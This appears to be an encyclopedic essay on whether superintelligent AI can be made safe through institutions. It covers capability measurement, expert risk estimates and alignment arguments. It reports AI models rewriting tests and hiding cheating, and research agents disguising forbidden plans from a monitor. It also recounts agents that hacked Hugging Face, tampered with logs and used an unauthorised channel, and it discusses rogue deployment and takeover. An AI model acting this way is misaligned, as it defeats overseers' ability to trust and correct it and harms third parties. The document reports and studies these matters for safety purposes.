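# Whether superintelligent AI can be secured by institutions rather than by favourable outcomes

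## What superintelligence is and what securing it would mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that clearly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain, including strategy, persuasion and research. No publicly known system met that description in late 2026, but AI companies are working towards one and their products improve every few months. Much of the debate is about whether such a system would turn out well. A separate question is whether people can make arrangements that would keep them safe even if it turned out badly. Answering it involves law, inspection and diplomacy as much as computer science.

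### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to bring the word "superintelligence" into general use. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes it as general artificial intelligence "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" and able to bring about revolutionary advances across a very wide range of sectors, far faster than people manage now. A chess program that can beat every living player is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess and so is not general. A system that could design a vaccine, plan a military campaign and persuade a hostile negotiator, each better than the best person alive, would come much closer.

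Companies have used the word in a similar sense. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by three founders of the company that makes ChatGPT, applies it to systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a machine that matches people at most intellectual work. The claims used to sell models in 2026 are narrower. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its researcher Noam Brown said the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Brown in a post published as thezvi, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. People can still outthink such a model in other domains, but superintelligence, as defined here, would leave them almost none where they could.

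Governments have started using the word too. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Donald Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which covers the companies' internal controls and outside auditors.

Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. If a programmer asks a system to make a faulty program pass its tests, an aligned system repairs the program, while a misaligned one might rewrite the tests, which earns the same score but leaves the fault in place. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, routinely looks for this kind of cheating. Its reviewers search test runs for "reward hacks" and rescore them before publishing a result, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Behavior when nobody is checking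 is the difficult part of the definition, because a system that behaves well under observation may not do so elsewhere.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. For example, a company might switch off a misbehaving AI agent (a model that acts on its own through a computer) and then learn that copies of it are running on machines the company cannot find. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge. The finding is about starting such a deployment, and staff still have control if they can discover it and shut it down.

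People could also lose control without the machine misbehaving. In *AI #197*, a later post, Mowshowitz argues that even an aligned superintelligence would create strong pressure to hand decisions over to it, and that nobody has a good plan for resisting that pressure. If he is right, a society could succeed at alignment and still give up control.

An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules, offices and enforcement powers that works regardless of who holds the offices. In bank examination, for example, the law gives examiners access to a bank whether or not its directors welcome them, and each new examiner has the same powers as the last. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) uses bank examiners to show what AI still lacks. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Anthropic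 then redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it was proprietary. Such an arrangement can produce useful knowledge, but it is not yet an institution in this sense because the researchers' access depended on the company's goodwill.

### How near the systems of late 2026 are

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. It was around 110 minutes for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with a harder set of tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty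 and colleagues, 2026). The time horizon is still growing exponentially. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that it doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The same update shows where the models still fall short. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The definition of superintelligence includes research, and choosing what to investigate is a large part of research. The systems of late 2026 therefore do not meet the definition, and nobody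 knows how far off they are. Mother Jones reports that even within the community most worried about AI, the consensus is that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

A working week is also a misleading figure for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, the share of the company's own research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but the task length at which agents succeed half the time is still a few hours at most. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* applies a stricter test, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. It finds about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated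 from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Part of that gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to each task. Naam notes that a specialist might need only a tenth of the time. A tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three or four times, which presumably reflects the unclear goals of real work and its dependence on other people. So Naam has a good case against using the benchmark to forecast what agents can do inside a company. His case against the claim that agents are improving quickly is weaker, since OpenAI's own figures show success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

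### Why the measuring is getting harder

A test can bracket a model's ability only if it contains tasks the model fails. METR (2026) reported that its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. Models soon solved many of the hard ones. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. The November suite adds much longer tasks, but these are hard to calibrate, because either someone must spend days on each one or METR must estimate the time.

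Another difficulty is that open-ended tasks are hard to score. A computer can check whether a program runs, but judging a research idea takes experts, who are slow and disagree with each other. Evaluators therefore have the most trouble scoring the work that would best distinguish a superintelligence from a very good programmer.

Models have also become better at recognising tests. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which AI agents explored 19 evaluations of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. A good result on an alignment test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, since a misaligned model could pass by behaving well only when it seems to be under test. The study does not establish that models behave better when they notice a test.

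### A good outcome and a secured one

Some plans for living with superintelligence rely on a favourable outcome, meaning that they work only if something nobody controls turns out well. They may depend on models trained by present methods being aligned, on progress being slow enough for safety research to keep up, or on the leading developers being careful. Such a plan could succeed, but it includes no response if the condition it depends on doesn't hold.

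Aviation does a great deal to train careful pilots, but it also has safeguards for when a pilot fails. A passenger with a careful pilot will very probably land safely. If the pilot's care is the only protection, though, the passenger loses it when the airline assigns a careless pilot, or a careful one who has slept badly. The people who design aviation systems expect this to happen. A second pilot can challenge the first, checklists catch forgotten steps, and an alarm sounds when the plane is too close to the ground. Rules limit hours on duty. After an accident, investigators independent of the airline find out what happened, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type.

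Here, securing a good outcome means having an arrangement that holds across many of the ways in which alignment, the pace of progress and the conduct of developers could turn out. Such an arrangement could still fail, and a good outcome could happen without one. If the world built superintelligence with no safeguards and it turned out to be friendly, the outcome would be good but not secured. That success would give little reason to expect another from the next system or the next company.

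The distinction is one of degree, because institutions also depend on things going right: inspectors must be competent, courts must enforce their orders, and governments must not be captured by the firms they regulate. Under a stronger arrangement, several of these safeguards have to fail together before disaster follows. How much protection this adds depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. Two pilots on the same roster may both be tired, so they offer less protection than two pilots on different rosters. Similarly, an AI system that could deceive its developers might deceive its inspectors by the same means.

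Aviation also had an advantage that superintelligence may lack, which is that people could investigate failures and try again. Its rules grew out of crashes that were terrible but not permanent setbacks. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were permanent, institutions would have to work without lessons from earlier failures. This is a reason to build them early, but also to doubt that anyone knows how to build them well.

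### Who has put the question this way

Bostrom and colleagues wrote one of the fullest early treatments of the institutional question. They assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence is coming, and work out what policy should then give more weight to. Their method, which they call a vector field, looks for changes of direction that people with different values could all accept. The special circumstances of superintelligence may be a reason to give an aim such as equality or continuity more importance than one does now, however much that is. For example, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk, so anyone who cares about fairness has reason to want her to share the benefits too.

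Two of their proposed aims bear directly on the difference between a good outcome and a secured one. The first, AI safety, calls for techniques that make a superintelligence behave as intended, at tolerable cost, and for conditions that encourage developers to use them. Without those conditions, good techniques could go unused in a race between developers, because a company that fears losing may refuse a delay or a safeguard that slows its product. The second aim is "conditional stabilization". If a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe, someone must be able to take drastic stabilising measures in time. Like an insurance policy, this doesn't require anyone to predict whether the emergency will come, only to have the means ready. Those means might include intensive global surveillance or a single dominant authority, which carry dangers of their own.

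OpenAI, itself a developer, reached some of the same conclusions in a 2023 post. It called for the leading projects to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast capability may grow each year, and for an international authority to carry out inspections. It also called for the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which it described as an open research question. That admission is a large part of the case for the other two proposals, because a company that does not yet know how to make its product safe has reason to want restraints that do not depend on its finding out in time. OpenAI nonetheless opposed stopping development, arguing that this would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

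Neither text settles the problem of timing. Bostrom and colleagues observe that well-considered norms and institutions typically take years or decades to develop and put in place. Faisal reports that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If that continued for three years, the length would double ten times, which is about a thousandfold increase. The trend may well not hold, especially for work that needs judgment. But a government that waits until the trend is beyond dispute before it starts building an institution is relying on progress being slow.

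## How far estimates of the outcome differ

AI researchers' estimates of the chance that advanced AI will end in permanent catastrophe run from 0% to 100%. Some of that spread is disagreement about what AI will do, but some comes from people answering different questions. Humanity could lose control of AI without going extinct, and an outcome could be very bad without either happening. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people use "doom" for existential catastrophe, extinction and permanent disempowerment. So two people who both put doom at 20% may have different events in mind. Some estimates cover the next year and others have no deadline. Some also assume a condition, such as nobody slowing development down, without estimating how likely it is.

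### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The experts estimated a chance of about one in three that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. These categories cover far more than extinction, since people might regret a bad outcome but recover from it.

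AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run the best-known series of surveys. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed these answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

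The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. News reports sometimes confuse the two. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% median the mean, which makes the respondents look less worried than they were.

AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, using responses researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. On the same question, the median estimate was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

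The median doubled while the mean barely moved, so opinion may have changed less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half the group gives 10% or more. Grace and colleagues found that this share was already between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question. The newer answers are nearly two years old, and the respondents had not seen the AI agents of 2026.

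Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, particularly if the disaster seems far off. But it would be odd to rank a 10% chance of extinction below other worries, so some respondents may not be very confident in their percentages.

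### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel called LEAP that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, which is far from extinction, and a takeover in which few people died would not count.

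In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

An unconditional estimate also requires the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier survey the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%. This figure is rough because it mixes averages with medians and combines two surveys. A commenter on the announcement also argues that the institute misreported the answers about the scenarios.

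Some forecasters on the panel wrote that they gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their estimates therefore depend on institutions responding in time, so a government could not consistently cite them as a reason to do nothing.

The panel was much more worried about smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The two groups differ much more on existential risk. Kauk cites an earlier tournament run by the institute in which the superforecasters' estimates were roughly a tenth of the experts'. The two groups seem to agree that AI will do serious harm, and to disagree mainly about how likely such harm is to grow into something permanent.

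### Estimates by named people

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning prompted others to give figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave his. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the technique behind current AI, answered a question from the BBC, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. The nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*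 (2026) gives the highest figure below, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, second-hand.

Paul Christiano followed in November. He helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave his estimates in a series of public lectures and in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*.

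| Who | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Next decade | None stated | Over 10% | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None stated | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | None reported | None reported | At least 10% | SMARTmania |
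| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None reported | None reported | About 50% | SMARTmania |
| Marcus Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About a coin flip | Christiano |

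Williams's estimate of 70% and Christiano's of even odds both assume that nobody slows AI development. Christiano hopes the real chance is much lower, because he does not expect developers to proceed as fast as possible, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high.

Christiano's estimates are also about takeover, an extreme form of loss of control, rather than extinction. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody did.

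Sceptics seldom appear in such tables because they seldom give a number. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, who doubts that an AI system could do the delicate work of making a virus able to wipe out humanity. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to making such estimates at all because she holds that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. Her objection is fair for the 10% figures. Hubinger thought survival the likelier result, so he will not have been shown wrong if humanity is alive and well in 2036. However, the difficulty of testing these estimates does not show that the risk is small.

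Some of the most worried people also give no percentage. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls extinction the most likely outcome. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has compared the present course to Russian roulette, presumably without meaning one in six as an estimate. Published percentages leave out many people on both sides, so they are a poor sample of informed opinion.

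### Why the numbers are weakly grounded

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of how many among millions of houses burned. Statisticians call such a set of comparable cases a reference class. Superintelligence has no reference class, because no species is known to have built something more capable than itself. Christiano, who has given estimates, told his audience that he had neither a reference class nor a quantitative model, and that any number was somebody's subjective opinion. Hinton, asked about his 10% figure, said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

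Who responds to a survey also affects its results. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 responded, and about 10% did so in the following round. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts took steps to limit such bias. But if researchers who give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were still twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 51% of respondents who gave that answer in the latest round would correspond to only about 34% of those invited.

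The AI Impacts sample could also understate concern. Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which the sample was drawn, so it probably includes too few of them. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that more senior employees at AI developers tend to be more concerned.

A more extreme case of self-selection comes from a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event began, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on nearly the same question, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. The organisers had also added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which brought the question closer to asking for an estimate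 conditional on that.

Wording can change answers even within one survey. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they thought this as likely as not by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, and the survey's organisers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. If experts are this inconsistent about when machines will be able to do people's jobs, their percentages for human extinction deserve little trust as precise figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take the 2023 survey because of its framing, and this inconsistency makes his objection hard to dismiss.

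Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. Hubinger, Hinton and Nanda all settled near 10%, which is also the latest survey's median. Even if they reached it separately, people who read the same arguments and hear each other's figures do not give independent estimates, and 10% is an obvious figure to choose for a danger that seems serious but unlikely. In an extreme example, Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including the published surveys. If so, adding their answers to a poll would not make it better informed.

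### Combining estimates that disagree

Even if every estimate were sound, the combined figure would depend heavily on the method used to combine them. For example, if half of a group of forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other half put it at 50%, the arithmetic mean is (1% + 50%) / 2 = 25.5%.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which here is about 0.1005. That corresponds to a probability of 0.1005 / 1.1005, or about 9%. Averaging the two probabilities directly gives 25.5%, nearly three times as much.

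Each method suits a different view of why the forecasters disagree. If one camp is right and an outsider has no idea which, the outsider should weight the camps equally, and the arithmetic mean gives 25.5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence. It also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. If everyone learns something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double as well, and 9% becomes about 17%. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Doubling the odds behind the pooled 25.5% gives about 41%, while doubling each forecaster's odds and then averaging gives about 34%.

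A serious weakness of the geometric mean is that very confident optimists can dominate it. If the optimistic half said 0.01% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 9% to about 1%. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else said. Some researchers in the 2023 survey answered 0%, so anyone applying this method to the survey must first decide what to replace the zeros with, and that choice could determine the result.

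Neither method makes the risk negligible in the original example. The pessimists there put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, so even if the optimists put it at zero, weighting the two camps gives a risk below 1% only if the pessimists have less than a 2% chance of being right. The surveys do not justify that much confidence in the optimists. They also do not justify treating catastrophe as certain, since even the pessimists think survival is equally likely. Another poll is unlikely to change this unless the respondents have learned something new about how advanced AI systems behave.

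## Reasons for and against expecting a good outcome

Optimists and pessimists now cite many of the same 2025 and 2026 findings about advanced AI systems against each other. The case for expecting disaster is older than this evidence. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) broke it into three steps to look for holes in each. The steps are that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that systems with such goals, in the numbers likely to exist, could take control of the future from humans. An optimist needs only one of these steps to fail, or needs people to see the danger and stop in time.

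### Whether training produces the intended goals

The AI models in use in 2026 mostly do what their users ask and refuse many requests that would hurt somebody. They learned this from examples and feedback rather than from a rule for each case, and they usually apply what they learned to requests that nobody anticipated.

Grace gives a reason to expect this to continue. A program that learns to draw faces from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. If AI learns human values from examples as accurately as it learns faces, its errors should be small, and more data should shrink them. She allows for one bad exception, in which training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act on its own. Its real goals could be almost anything.

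Grace also doubts that a useful system has to pursue goals in a dangerous way. Arguments for catastrophe often assume a maximiser, a system that always takes whichever action best serves a single aim and therefore has a use for every resource it can get. Real systems could pursue their goals much less strictly. An AI that tries to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast as a manager would, and never try to manipulate everybody's brains. Customers might prefer such a system, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably. But she was writing in 2022, when most demand was for systems that turned a prompt into text or a picture. Companies have since built agents that work on a task for hours, so the commercial pressure to build goal-seeking systems is stronger now.

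Pessimists start from how models are trained. In much of training, a model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more common. The score reflects only what the scorer can see. The first of Paul Christiano's November 2026 lectures describes an escalating conflict between developers and the systems they build. Christiano argues that this kind of training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes make the cheating cleverer, as one would expect, because they apply only to cheating that somebody catches. A model can therefore avoid them by hiding its cheating as well as by stopping, and training reinforces both.

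Cohen (2026) argues in *The loss of control of AI* that an agent trained to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward if it can confidently do so, which requires blocking human control. On this view, the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence for a good outcome, because they could not be confident of succeeding. Cohen also discusses making an agent assume the worst about unfamiliar actions, imitate people, or care only about the near future. These remedies all appear to make the agent less capable, so a company that adopts one may lose business to competitors that don't.

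The weak point in Cohen's argument is the assumption that a system trained by reward ends up wanting reward. A child whose parents praise her for tidying may become tidy rather than learn to seek praise. A model could likewise pick up many habits that happened to score well, which would make it closer to the loose systems Grace describes.

On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from the developers' own documents. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the models cheat in ordinary work. They do show that current models often put the score ahead of honesty when the two conflict, even after developers have tried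 to prevent it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the bleakest conclusion. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current methods give people very little ability to choose what future an AI steers towards, and that most of the futures it could steer towards are bad. The evidence from cheating does not support so strong a conclusion, because a model that cheats on a test has learned something its developers did not want but has usually also learned much that they did want.

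### Whether AI could repair its own alignment

Christiano told Patel that better scoring should help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Much of the remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a small version of this plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

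In one experiment, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked as automated alignment researchers and tried to repair ten known failures in smaller models. The failures included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results but were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model.

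The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap. The researchers then took the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

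For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly persisted when an auditing program tried to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

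The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the human researchers could not revise a proposal after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The repairs were also partial. The full set of agents and tools closed 23% of the gap in one sycophancy comparison and 29% in another.

A further experiment came closer to the plan's requirement that a weaker system align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. A score of 65% is impressive for so little data, but it covers only the ten failures in the study. The two models were also almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on a common index, whereas a superintelligence would be much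 further ahead of the people responsible for it.

The agents sometimes cheated too, and a monitor caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of those caught had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that had to approve it. None of the cheats became a reported result. However, Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

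Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could go badly wrong even if the agents are not plotting anything. Researchers can score an agent's work on fixing sycophancy, but they cannot score its assessment of whether a superintelligence is safe to release, because releasing the system to find out would not be safe. They have to infer the answer from indirect evidence such as honesty tests, and people are unreliable judges of those inferences. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will therefore tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

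Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how researchers will combine the evidence. Suppose five studies find that a new system is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If they all depend on one assumption that has a one in 20 chance of being false, the chance that all five are wrong is at least one in 20. Copies of one model share training data and blind spots, so their studies would be closer to the second case. Human scientists have shared blind spots too, as when 19th-century physicists believed in an invisible medium that carried light. Experiments eventually corrected them, but researchers might not discover a shared mistake about a superintelligence until it causes a disaster.

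The two papers are compatible. AI can already quickly reduce failures that people know how to measure, for about $4 an hour. The optimist's plan also requires AI to be good at recognising failures that nobody has measured, which the August study does not test.

### Whether failures show early enough to fix

Engineers make most technology safe by watching it fail and repairing it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, told AI Impacts in 2019 that he expected this to work for AI too, because development would be fairly gradual and researchers would correct safety problems as they came up. This can only work if failures appear while they are still small and someone notices them.

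An incident in July 2026 tested both conditions. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and had intended each agent to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents instead coordinated on an unauthorised message board and, over several days, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the investigators came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

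Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post under the same title, writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the full report, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 took part in the attack.

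OpenAI was slow to find out. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company established only on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

The Decoder, reporting OpenAI's initial account, wrote that the agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions, but investigators later concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the scorer worked. A company that acted on the first account might have hidden the solutions better without addressing the cause. The agents' transcripts were not fully reliable either, since 7% of those examined were spoofed.

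An optimist can point to several features of this incident. The harm was small, the agents were far from superintelligent, and outsiders published a detailed account six weeks after the attack. Apart from the redactions the report flags, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the outsiders' conclusions. METR has since urged companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings, which is much like how aviation became safer.

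Christiano is more pessimistic about the hack, which he thinks followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and did not have the ambition to take over completely. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

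The July incident probably won't be the last warning, since METR has documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major AI companies. Whether warnings will continue right up to the most dangerous system is harder to say. A system capable enough to expect a human response would have reason to avoid small failures that might provoke one. Detection would also need to be much faster. A week's delay did limited damage in July, but it might be too long with agents that could copy themselves and hide. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to notice when things start to go wrong.

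### Whether progress will be gradual

Gradual AI progress would allow time to learn from failures. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. He changed his mind about the near term largely because AI companies are getting closer to automating their own research.

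Automating AI research could speed up progress, because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Suppose that one doubling of AI capability takes ten months and that each doubling shortens the next by a fifth. Successive doublings take 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 months, so five of them take about 34 months instead of 50. But research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, and the dispute is about which effect is larger. If each doubling requires a quarter more work than the last, the two effects cancel out, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and every doubling takes ten months.

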